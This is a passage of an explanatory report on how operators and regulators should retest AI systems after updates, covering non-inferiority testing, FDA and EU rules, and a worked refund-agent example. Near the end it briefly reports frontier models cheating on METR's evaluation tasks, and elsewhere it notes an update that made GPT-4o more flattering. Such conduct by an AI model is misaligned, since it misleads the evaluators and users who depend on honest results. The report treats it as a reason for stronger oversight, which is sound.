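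Non-inferiority tests reject good updates when there is too little data. Zhang, Wu and Qian trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then trained them further, which in one experiment raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The release test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit, and none of the proposed updates passed. Keeping the old version is safe if it is satisfactory, but less so if the update also repairs a security fault.

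### Testing both versions on the same requests

An operator can get more from a limited test by giving both versions the same requests. Some requests are harder than others, and if each version receives its own sample, one may simply get an easier set. A paired test removes this source of error. For the two versions' scores on a request,

variance of the difference = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance

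The covariance is large when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same requests, as successive versions usually do.

Suppose both versions decide 90% of refunds correctly, they disagree on 5%, and the shop will accept a drop in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at 95% confidence, the shop would need about 2,800 requests for each version if it used separate samples. If both versions handled the same requests, it would need about 770 in total, and would have to find the correct answer only for the 40 or so on which they disagree. On the rest, both versions are right or both are wrong, so those requests don't affect the difference between their scores.

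Balachandran builds a procedure called DISCERN on this fact. It has two stages:

1. Both versions process the same stream of requests, and the operator counts disagreements. If the evidence shows that the share of changed decisions is below the acceptable decline, the update passes without anyone checking an answer.
2. Otherwise, people label a random selection of the disagreements, meaning that they determine the correct answer for each. The calculation gives more weight to cases that had a lower chance of selection, so that the selection does not bias the result.

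As with leakage certificates, the operator can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. An AI judge may help choose which disagreements people label. A bad judge can waste effort, but it cannot make the verdict invalid. But nobody may choose a case because its outcome already looks bad. If the shop labelled mainly the refunds that customers had complained about, the guarantee would no longer hold.

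In tests that allowed accuracy to fall by 1 percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Harmless updates with too many disagreements to pass this way needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every request up to the verdict. DISCERN raised an alarm for 98.6% of the updates that reduced accuracy by at least 2 points, and raised none in 2,406 trials of updates that did not reduce accuracy.

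Most of these updates were small changes to simple classifiers, such as retraining with a different random seed, and typically changed fewer than 1 decision in 1,000. An operator who installs a new base model will rarely get a verdict without labels. The language models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters and did classification tasks, and the guarantee does not cover open-ended writing. Operators should not rely on an engineer's description of a change as minor, because one of the other updates compressed the classifier, apparently just to save computing power, and typically lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

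Passing DISCERN with a 1-point limit would not rule out severe failures, because one point is 100 decisions in 10,000. The shop would still need to replay its old requests and check the changed decisions for severe failures.

### Ten small declines

Suppose the shop accepts a decline of up to 2 points at each update and always compares the new version with the one it replaces. Accuracy could then fall from 90% to 70% over ten updates, even if each one passed a correctly run test. The inherited confidence also falls. If the shop starts with 95% confidence in the original failure rate and is 90% confident at each update that the new version is no worse, its guaranteed confidence drops to 85% after one update, 75% after two, and zero by the tenth.

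Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical AI and found that it occurred regularly in simulations of simple approval policies. They also warn that a company may change its product for commercial reasons, for example to make it harder for competitors to compare their products with it. They therefore define an acceptable update as one that improves on at least one measure and is non-inferior on the others.

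Small allowed declines can add up over many updates, even when the shop controls its statistical errors. If the shop tested ten harmful updates, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, there could be a 40% chance that at least one passed. Balachandran shows how to divide a single error allowance among all future tests, so that the chance of any false verdict stays below 5%. But if each test allows a 2-point decline, the score could still fall by 20 points over ten updates, even if every verdict is correct.

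The usual remedy is a fixed reference version, which serves the same purpose as a well-chosen base aircraft. The shop keeps the agent it first trusted and requires every later version to be within 2 points of it, however many updates separate them. Zhang, Wu and Qian mention a cumulative budget as an alternative. If the shop allowed a total decline of 4 points and two updates had each used 2, the next update would have to show no decline.

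A fixed reference does not protect later improvements. If accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, an update that lowers it to 88% would still pass. The shop can prevent this by also comparing each update with the current version. Feng, Emerson and Simon consider policies that test a new version against all the earlier approved ones. Each extra comparison makes a bad approval less likely, but it also makes a good update more likely to fail for lack of data.

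The reference also has to keep working. It may be unable to use a new payment system, or the supplier may withdraw the model. The shop can save the reference's decisions on old requests, but once the reference stops working, the shop can't find out what it would have decided on new ones. If the shop tests every update on the same saved requests, some versions will also do well by luck. In another simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, the operator tried 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed an ordinary test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when the test was corrected for the number of candidates.

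The shop will therefore have to replace its reference from time to time. It should do this while the old reference still runs, so it can compare the two on fresh requests. Each replacement can lower the standard by another 2 points unless the shop deducts the possible loss from a long-term budget.

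## Existing rules for re-approving a changed AI system

The shop sets its own limits on how much worse its refund agent may get, and nobody checks whether it keeps to them. A company that sells AI for reading chest X-rays has less freedom, because a regulator authorised the product and may have to authorise it again after an update. Regulators, AI developers and researchers have each proposed ways to decide when a change needs a full review. The proposals differ from one another, and from differences training, in who declares the change, what triggers the review and what evidence the developer must supply.

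### Change plans for AI medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is cumbersome for manufacturers that want to retrain a model whenever new patient data arrive. In 2019 the FDA suggested a remedy, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. In its application, the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

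The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It keeps the three parts that the FDA's December 2024 edition set out:

- a description of each planned change, including the performance the changed device should reach
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with the pass marks fixed in advance
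- an assessment of each change's benefits and risks, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes may include retraining on more data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from a new make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer links each change to tests for that change, much as an aircraft manufacturer proposes training for each row of a differences table.

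One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Before releasing the new version, the manufacturer must show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that the software detects instability as reliably as the original device, within a margin set in the plan. This second requirement is a non-inferiority test against a fixed reference. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to market that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

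The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, to guard against gradual decline and protect recent improvements. If a version fails and they cannot trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, manufacturers must record the failure and leave the change out.

#### What falls outside the plan

A second example is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan allows the manufacturer to extend it to more phones and tablets, provided their cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two suitable smartphones without applying again, but needs a new authorisation to add a heat-sensing camera. It also needs one to offer the software directly to patients, because that creates risks the plan does not address.

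Even a change listed in the authorised plan can require a new application if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes the planned change but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so the FDA would want to review the change. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can have its devices seized or face a court injunction.

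If a change isn't in the plan but does not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer can still document it without a new application. A significant change needs a new application unless the FDA has accepted it in advance as part of the plan and the manufacturer follows that plan. The FDA notes that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes in a plan.

Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Changes that the FDA has not reviewed individually therefore cannot become the standard for other products. But once the FDA clears a modified version in a later application, that version can serve as the reference, so the standard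 can still change step by step.

#### Fibresolve

Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of affected patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of unaffected patients it rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

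These tests measure how often the device is right but give little information about which diagnoses changed. That matters to doctors who have learned where the old version tended to fail. The FDA partly addresses this by asking manufacturers to tell users about changes and, where appropriate, to update users' training, which amounts to differences training.

Most manufacturers have not used the system. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a change plan, and 15 of those were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so the figure may understate current use.

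#### A list written before the change exists

In both aviation and medicine, the manufacturer drafts the list of changes and the regulator reviews it. An aircraft manufacturer writes its list after designing the aircraft, while the maker of an AI medical device writes its list before training the new model. Writing the list first makes it harder to adjust the tests to fit the results, but it also means the list cannot include the side effects of training.

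The FDA expects the manufacturer to check specifications that a change might affect unintentionally, but this covers only properties that someone has specified. Usama and Qadir point out that the FDA's plans and a similar exemption in EU law both rely on evidence that an update changed behaviour only in the ways its developer declared. They knew of no method that produced such evidence for language models before they proposed their leakage test. The gap matters less for a device that gives one of a few answers about one kind of scan, because a large set of test images can cover most of what it does. An agent that writes messages and uses a dozen tools has far more behaviour that no specification covers.

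### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For many kinds of system, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

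The test based on purpose can apply even when the model stays the same. If an agent had been assessed for ranking job applications and its provider adapted it to recommend dismissals as well, the new purpose could require a new assessment. Pilots do not need a new type rating when the purpose of their flights changes, although airlines do train them for new kinds of route.

These obligations do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. The shop's refund agent would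 probably fall outside both groups.

The Act sets a single threshold, and only changes above it need a new assessment. It has nothing like the intermediate levels of differences training. The provider makes the initial judgement about whether a change crosses the threshold, and has a financial incentive to decide that it doesn't.

A costly review can also discourage updates that would make a product safer. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and expense of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would add change control plans to EU medical device law. These plans would allow some updates, but only ones the manufacturer could anticipate when it applied, and updates to innovative devices are often difficult to anticipate.

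### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Providers normally have to involve independent outside evaluators, but can do without them for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Broadly, a provider must show that:

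- it does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk

This resembles the FAA's T1 test of whether two aircraft are equivalent. But the last condition depends on what the provider knows. A provider that looks less carefully for differences will know of fewer, and the 737 MAX showed how much a difference can matter when evaluators never hear about it.

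The benchmarks also measure dangerous abilities, so a lower score is better. A successor that knows less about biology may qualify even if it handles refunds worse, and a successor may fail to qualify even if it is better at everything. Qualifying for the code's lighter treatment is therefore little help in deciding whether an agent should keep its freedom in an ordinary job.

#### When developers repeat their own evaluations

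The leading developers have written similar triggers into their safety frameworks, which set out how they test for dangerous abilities. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. This meant either at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

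Anthropic measured changes from the last assessed model, so small updates could add up to trigger a new assessment. Two updates that each doubled effective compute would together reach the fourfold threshold, though neither would alone. The time limit covered improvements that add little compute. Neither trigger required anyone to list what had changed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models, agents that substantially advanced the limits of AI ability, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI made a model available, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if they made an earlier report on the model's abilities or safeguards inapplicable. This last condition resembles the changed product rule, under which a change is significant if it undermines the assumptions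 behind an aircraft's certification. However, OpenAI has to run some tests even on updates it believes to be minor in order to notice unexpected gains.

Feng and colleagues criticise such frameworks for using success or failure on autonomous tasks as a threshold. Suppose one agent can earn money alone, and another can do so only if a user clicks "approve" once. The second fails a test of full autonomy, but in practice the two pose similar risks. An update could therefore make an agent considerably more dangerous without changing its test result.

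All of these triggers concern severe harm from powerful models. An update that doubled the refund agent's rate of wrong payments or made a model more flattering, as happened with GPT-4o, would not set them off unless the update also brought a jump in a dangerous ability.

### Autonomy certificates

The certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues deal with agents in everyday use. Each sets the highest of five levels of autonomy at which an agent may operate, defined by the role left to the user:

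1. The user is the operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. The user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent.
3. The user is a consultant, who advises while the agent takes the lead.
4. The user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs permission for an important action.
5. The user is an observer, who can watch and switch the agent off but not otherwise direct it.

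To get a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body, which might be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own private tests, so it has evidence that the developer does not control.

A certificate can lapse after an update because changing one part of an agent may change when it consults its user. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing a database encounters new situations in which it should ask permission. The developer then submits the updated agent with a revised case. If the update is minor, an examiner who approved the previous case can review the revised one faster.

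The proposed test is an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it does not reach the required success rate, a user gives it more help in each later round, and the agent's level depends on how much help it ends up needing. Starting from no help, it can take five rounds to place an agent at the lowest level. An examiner can save effort by starting at the agent's expected level, which could also make renewal easier.

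This test may not suit updates well, because a better model needs less help. Suppose the shop's agent is certified at level 4 and its new model completes every test task alone. The evaluation would place the agent at level 5, even if the shop still wanted it to ask before issuing large refunds. The outside body would also have to test whether the agent asks when it should.

### Suspension at every model version

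By contrast, *Recursive Governance*, written for banks and other financial institutions, requires that an agent be suspended at every new model version, however small the change, until it has been revalidated. The institution may not waive this rule for agents in the two highest of three risk tiers.

The supplier controls the model and can release a new version on its own schedule, so an institution that reviews only its own changes may not notice. The proposed system therefore queries the supplier's software for the current version at regular intervals. It also checks the agent's standing instructions each time the agent runs, and suspends the agent if they no longer match the registered text. Nobody then has to declare these changes or judge whether they are minor.

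The other reason concerns the monitoring system, which converts the agent's written reasoning into numbers and compares recent work with an average taken from approved examples. A new model may express its reasoning differently, which would make the old average meaningless. The monitor could then raise false alarms or, worse, leave the institution wrongly confident that it was still monitoring the agent properly. After a version change, the institution must discard the old average and build a new one during validation.

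This second reason applies only to operators who monitor agents in a similar way, while the first applies more widely. DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools, is similarly cautious because it requires the applicant to show that a qualification still applies.

The amount of testing depends on the agent's risk tier, which reflects the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools. An agent in the top tier needs at least 500 samples of reasoning, tests with malicious instructions, and tests of extreme values in its requests to tools. An agent in the lowest tier needs 50 samples and only a check on the overall pattern of its outputs. People must review at least a tenth of the samples, so someone must read at least 50 after every version change to a top-tier agent. That is a modest amount of work for a bank that changes models twice a year, but it would be a lot if a supplier released a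 version every week.

When an agent is suspended for failing validation, the system also blocks every agent that relies on its work, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others. The simulation used artificial numbers instead of real agents' reasoning, so it demonstrates the blocking rule but doesn't test whether the monitor would detect dangerous behaviour. An operator that can keep the old version running could avoid much of this disruption by validating the new one before switching.

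### Grading the change and grading the risk

| Rule or proposal | Who declares the change | What triggers a full review | Evidence for a smaller change | How it sorts changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences training | Manufacturer; a board evaluates the list | Level E differences, or failed tests | Training and checks matched to each difference | Five levels |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer, in advance; the FDA authorises the plan | A significant change outside the plan or its methods | Tests agreed in the plan, or records only if the change is not significant | Three routes |
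| EU AI Act | Provider | A substantial modification | No new conformity assessment | One line |
| EU code of practice | Provider | Failure to show that the model is similarly safe or safer | Lightweight benchmarks and reasons for expecting no added risk | One line for each risk |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Nobody needs to list the changes | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | A preliminary assessment | One line |
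| Autonomy certificates | Developer | A change to the agent or its environment, unless minor | An updated case and a faster review | One line, not yet defined |
| *Recursive Governance* | Nobody; software detects it | Any new model version or change of instructions | No lighter option | No distinction by size |

None of the AI rules grades the size of a change as finely as aviation does. The FDA comes closest, because it ties particular tests to particular changes, but a manufacturer has to negotiate these tests for each device. Manufacturers have no general scale for judging in advance how much evidence a new data source or a retrained model will require.

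Several proposals have numbered levels, but none of these grade the change to a system. Feng and colleagues grade an agent's freedom, and *Recursive Governance* grades the risk an agent poses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, proposes six levels, T0 to T5 (unrelated to the FAA's tests T1 to T6), for the strength of the claims that evidence can support about a system. The highest level requires a system to remain trustworthy as its operators make controlled changes. According to the survey, evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change.

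An operator that considers only an agent's risk when deciding how much to retest it can test too much after a minor change and too little after a major one. *Recursive Governance* requires 500 new samples for a top-tier agent after someone corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions, but only 50 for a lowest-tier agent after its supplier replaces the entire model.

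## Graded requalification of one AI agent, worked through

A scheme borrowed from differences training would match the test to the size of the change. The example below uses the refund agent to show how that might work. No regulator uses these levels for AI agents, and the shop's figures are invented.

The agent handles 10,000 requests a month. It pays refunds of up to £100 without approval, and an employee approves larger ones. The payment software enforces the limit, so a new model can't exceed it by misreading an instruction. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for industrial plants, where separate software checks every action the AI proposes before it takes effect.

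Pilots have one grade for training and another for checking, but a single letter grade is enough for the agent because the shop mainly needs to know how to test it.

| Level | When it applies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | The change affects no decision, and no harm follows if the agent ignores it | None at the time; routine spot checks include it |
| B | The agent must apply one fact or rule | Targeted test on saved requests |
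| C | The agent must use one tool or follow one procedure | Targeted test in a copy of the real system |
| D | Many decisions may change together | Full trial on old requests, then on live ones alongside the incumbent |
| E | Nobody can say which decisions will stay the same | Full trial, then supervised live work |

From Level C upwards, the shop first runs the changed agent with the old instructions to see how much carries over. This untrained trial is the counterpart of the FAA's T2. As in aviation, the highest level in the table applies to the whole change.

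### A reworded instruction

A developer tidies the agent's instructions, replacing "Confirm that the order belongs to the customer who is asking" with "Check the order". The edit also changes how the agent's replies begin.

| Difference | Changes a procedure | Could affect other decisions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies open with the customer's first name | No | No | A |
| Shorter instruction about checking the order | Not intentionally | Yes | B |

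Only the greeting edit qualifies for Level A, though the developer may regard both edits as cosmetic. The customer gets the same refund with either greeting. The edit to the order check is different because an agent that only checks whether the order exists could pay someone who quotes a stranger's order number.

For the targeted test, the shop prepares 300 requests in which the order belongs to someone else. If the agent pays none of them, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent would pay fewer than 1% of such requests. If such requests make up 2% of the traffic, the agent would make at most about two wrong payments a month. The test may take an afternoon, and the agent keeps its full freedom under the old wording until it is over.

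The assessor still has to guess whether the edit affected anything besides the order check. Running 1,000 ordinary requests under both wordings would help, provided the shop also runs the old wording twice to see how many decisions change by chance. Some doubt would remain, but the shop can reasonably accept it for an edit it can reverse in a minute.

### A new payment tool

The shop then moves to another payment company. The model stays the same.

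| Difference | Changes a procedure | Could affect other decisions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts are in pounds instead of pence | Yes | No | C |
| After a timeout, the refund may already have gone through | Yes | No | C |
| The tool can send money to a different card | Yes | Yes | D, unless the shop disables this |
| Refunds are final, whereas staff could cancel the old ones for 24 hours | No | No | None |

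Fraudsters could exploit the option to pay a different card, so the shop disables it in the payment software. This removes the difference, and the change is now at Level C.

In the untrained trial, the agent gets only the payment company's description of the tool and works in a copy of the system that moves no money. If it responds to a timeout by paying again, the shop adds a note about timeouts and runs a targeted test on new cases. Meanwhile, the agent still decides which refunds to grant, but an employee enters the payments.

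The last row has no level because the agent doesn't need to do anything differently, and no test result would make a payment reversible. The change still matters because each mistake now costs more, so the shop could lower the limit to £50 for the first month. A differences table for agents therefore needs to record whether people can undo a mistake, as well as what the agent must learn.

#### A staged system for upgrading robot skills

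Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a system of this kind for a simulated robot arm. Each new version of a skill, such as grasping, has to pass four checks:

- the rest of the system can still use it
- the existing rules still cover everything it can do
- it behaves acceptably in trial runs
- the system can still recover if it fails

The new version then goes through isolated tests and runs in parallel with the old one before it takes control. Monitoring continues afterwards, and the system can restore the old version.

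The behaviour check exists because a skill can get worse without any action breaking a rule. In one example, a new grasping skill squeezes 40% harder and skips an alignment step. The force is still below the safety limit and the step was optional, so software that checks actions one at a time does not flag either change. Comparing the two versions over many grasps would reveal the difference.

In the main screening experiment, the first screen stopped 18 of 24 deliberately faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 harmless ones. The six it missed were close to its thresholds. One kind, for example, raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, when the threshold was 0.05. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught all six. They also found that by the last of six rounds, a system that installed every upgrade immediately had an unsafe activation rate of 60%, while the staged system's rate was zero.

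Staging the upgrades slowed the arm's improvement. It completed 65.5% of its tasks with no upgrades, 67.4% with staged ones and 72.9% with immediate ones. The staged system therefore kept only about a quarter of the gain, though this share is very uncertain because the results varied so much between runs. In another experiment, the system stopped every faulty upgrade but apparently refused 54 to 64% of the harmless ones. (Qin and colleagues call this figure a false-accept rate, but the system accepted no faulty upgrades in that test.) The perfect score on harmless upgrades may therefore depend on where the operator sets the thresholds.

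The researchers also designed the faults to match the kinds of problem the checks look for, so an unexpected fault could be harder to catch. Above all, the software that plans the arm's work never changed, so the results are relevant to the shop's new payment tool but provide little evidence about replacing the model.

### A fine-tune on a new policy

Next, the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, and the supplier offers to fine-tune the model on 2,000 examples of the new policy.

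| Difference | Changes a procedure | Could affect other decisions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts returns 31 to 60 days after delivery | Yes | Yes | D |
| Decisions on all other requests | Not intentionally | Unknown | D |
| Explains refusals with the new time limit | Yes | No | B |

The shop should first ask why the supplier wants to retrain the model. Writing "60 days" into the instructions would probably be a Level B change. Fine-tuning makes sense if the policy has too many exceptions to write down, but it is a Level D change because it may alter decisions on unrelated subjects.

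The full trial starts with the 30,000 requests from the agent's clean record. Suppose 1,800 of them concern late returns, for which the old decisions no longer show what the agent should do. That leaves 28,200 usable requests. If the new version decides 2% of them differently, an employee has 564 decisions to review, which takes 47 hours at five minutes each. If none is a severe failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the new version's rate of severe failures on such requests is below about 1 in 9,400.

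The shop has less evidence about late returns. Reviewing 600 of them takes another 50 hours, and finding no errors supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 200 on the error rate. The agent could therefore go back to handling ordinary requests on its own while an employee continues to approve late returns.

During the trial, the incumbent continues to work autonomously on everything except returns made after 31 to 60 days. It would refuse these under the old policy, so an employee handles them.

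Deciding when to move the change to Level E is difficult. The FAA does this when an aircraft fails the handling test. The shop might accept unexpected changes in 2% of decisions and treat 20% as evidence of an essentially new model, but nobody has established what the threshold between those figures should be. FAA boards also rely on judgement, but they have decades of experience with aircraft.

### A new base model

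Finally, the supplier replaces the base model.

| Difference | Changes a procedure | Could affect other decisions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions | Unknown | Unknown | E |
| Questions the agent asks customers | Unknown | Unknown | E |
| Response to instructions written for the old model | Unknown | Yes | E |
| Format in which the agent sends amounts to the payment tool | The shop can check | No | C |

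The table is of little use here because the shop has to run the tests before it can fill in most of it, whereas an FAA board uses its table to choose the tests. Level E still clearly applies, because the shop doesn't know what has changed.

An untrained trial on 1,000 old requests shows where the new model handles the old instructions badly. The shop revises those instructions, then runs the full trial on different requests. The format check is worth automating early, because Vyas and colleagues expect an update to break the output format more often than it damages the model's reasoning.

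Supervised live work comes last, to cover the conversations with customers that saved files can't reproduce. The successor proposes each refund and an employee approves it. In three weeks it handles about 7,000 requests. If there are no severe failures, the shop can be 95% confident that their rate is below about 1 in 2,300. That bound is much weaker than the old record's 1 in 10,000, so the shop also needs the results from the old requests.

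#### Returning freedom one skill at a time

The new model may soon prove reliable on lost parcels but not on damage claims. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes granting autonomy separately for each skill. An agent first only observes. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, later prepares actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

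Most promotions require the agent's correction rate, the share of outputs that people had to correct, to be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Where a reliable automatic quality score exists, enough outputs must also reach a passing score. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if people correct it too often or the requests it receives become too unfamiliar. It is sensible to demote without waiting for approval, since the agent could do damage before people met to restrict it.

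The formula would need changes for updated agents. It promotes an agent only for improving, so a successor that needed no corrections from the start could never earn promotion. Only errors and unfamiliar requests trigger demotion, so a new version would keep the old one's freedom until one of these occurred. The shop would have to add a rule that a Level E change returns every skill to supervision.

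A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the shop plants 20 bad proposals and the employee catches 12, the employee is probably missing about 40% of errors like these. If the employee made ten corrections in the real work, the agent probably made about 17 mistakes in total.

Weber and Taneja have not tested whether the promotion and demotion rules work. Their small pilot looked at writing quality, using 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and an AI judge to score the answers.

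### Keeping the incumbent

If the successor fails its test, the shop can keep using the old agent, whereas an airline cannot return a pilot who fails a check to an earlier state. The shop loses only the expected improvement and the cost of the test, so it can be strict.

For this fallback to work, the shop has to save the old agent's instructions, tool settings and memory, and keep access to the old model. During the trial, the new agent should write its notes to a separate memory, or the old agent may later act on them. Restoring the old agent doesn't recover money that the new one has paid out.

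In the robot experiments, returning to the old version worked in about 80% of attempts. Qin and colleagues estimate that it would have worked in 58% without their advance check on recovery. The shop should therefore rehearse the return before it switches, especially if the update also changes the payment tool.

If the incumbent applies an outdated policy or has a security fault that the update fixes, the shop can lower the incumbent's limit or send the affected requests to staff while testing the successor.

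### When new versions arrive before the tests end

*‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. These models did not each replace the one before, since Neon sits between Hydrogen and Carbon in the range, so an operator would not normally move through all four. But Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app seven weeks after Argon's release.

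Suppose the supervised period lasts three weeks and a new version arrives every two weeks. If the shop switches to each version on release and restarts the supervised period, the agent never leaves supervision.

#### Skipping versions

The shop could instead finish testing one version, adopt it, and then test whichever is newest. From the third week it would always have an approved version, between three and seven weeks old. But an employee would be supervising a newer version all the time. If the shop upgraded only every six months, supervision would take three weeks in 26, or about 12% of the time.

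Skipping versions makes each step larger, so more upgrades will need the higher levels. It also delays repairs. A reasonable policy would be to skip releases by default but install any that fixes a fault affecting the shop. The shop should compare each candidate with the version it uses, because the supplier's release notes may cover only the changes since the previous release.

#### Automated testing and its cost

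Running the tests can be cheap. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a refund request needs 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs 4.5 cents, and all 30,000 old requests cost $1,350. Reviewing the changed decisions takes more work. If 5% of the decisions change, an employee needs 125 hours, or about three working weeks, to review the 1,500 cases.

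More complex work costs far more to test. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon averaged $6.44 and about 21 minutes per task on the firm's general index. On the firm's coding tests, the average cost per task ranged from $6.86 for Neon to $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. At $6.44 each, 30,000 tasks would cost about $193,000, excluding human review of results that a computer could not score.

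AI is less helpful for designing the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The shop can use software to rerun old requests and flag changed decisions, but people should still choose the difficult cases and decide what counts as a severe failure.

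The shop also cannot rely on outside evaluators for this work. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release, which is as long as the shop's two-week gap between versions. In that time, METR used only five tasks to evaluate the model's effect on AI research, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

#### Running both versions in parallel

In parallel running, both versions of the agent receive the live requests, but only the current version acts on them. An employee needs to examine only the requests on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the 7,000 requests received in three weeks, the employee has 350 to examine, which takes about 29 hours at five minutes each. Approving all 7,000 at one minute each would take 117 hours, and the employee would be more likely to stop paying attention.

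Parallel running can also reveal faults that isolated tests miss. In the robot experiments, it revealed 40% of the problems detected before activation. One kind of problem, unstable repeated attempts, never appeared in the isolated tests.

Parallel running cannot show what a customer would have replied to the successor's question. It could still shorten the supervised period, because the shop would need to supervise only requests that involve a conversation. If the period fell from three weeks to one, the successor could leave supervision before the next version arrived. Parallel running also takes time, but the incumbent keeps working unsupervised throughout.

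### When measurement becomes harder

Faster testing helps only if the tests still measure what matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes how the strongest models began to exceed the range of the tasks or to cheat on them.

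A trend can also be more certain than the result for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could change an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Requalification depends on comparing two particular versions, so a reliable trend is not enough.

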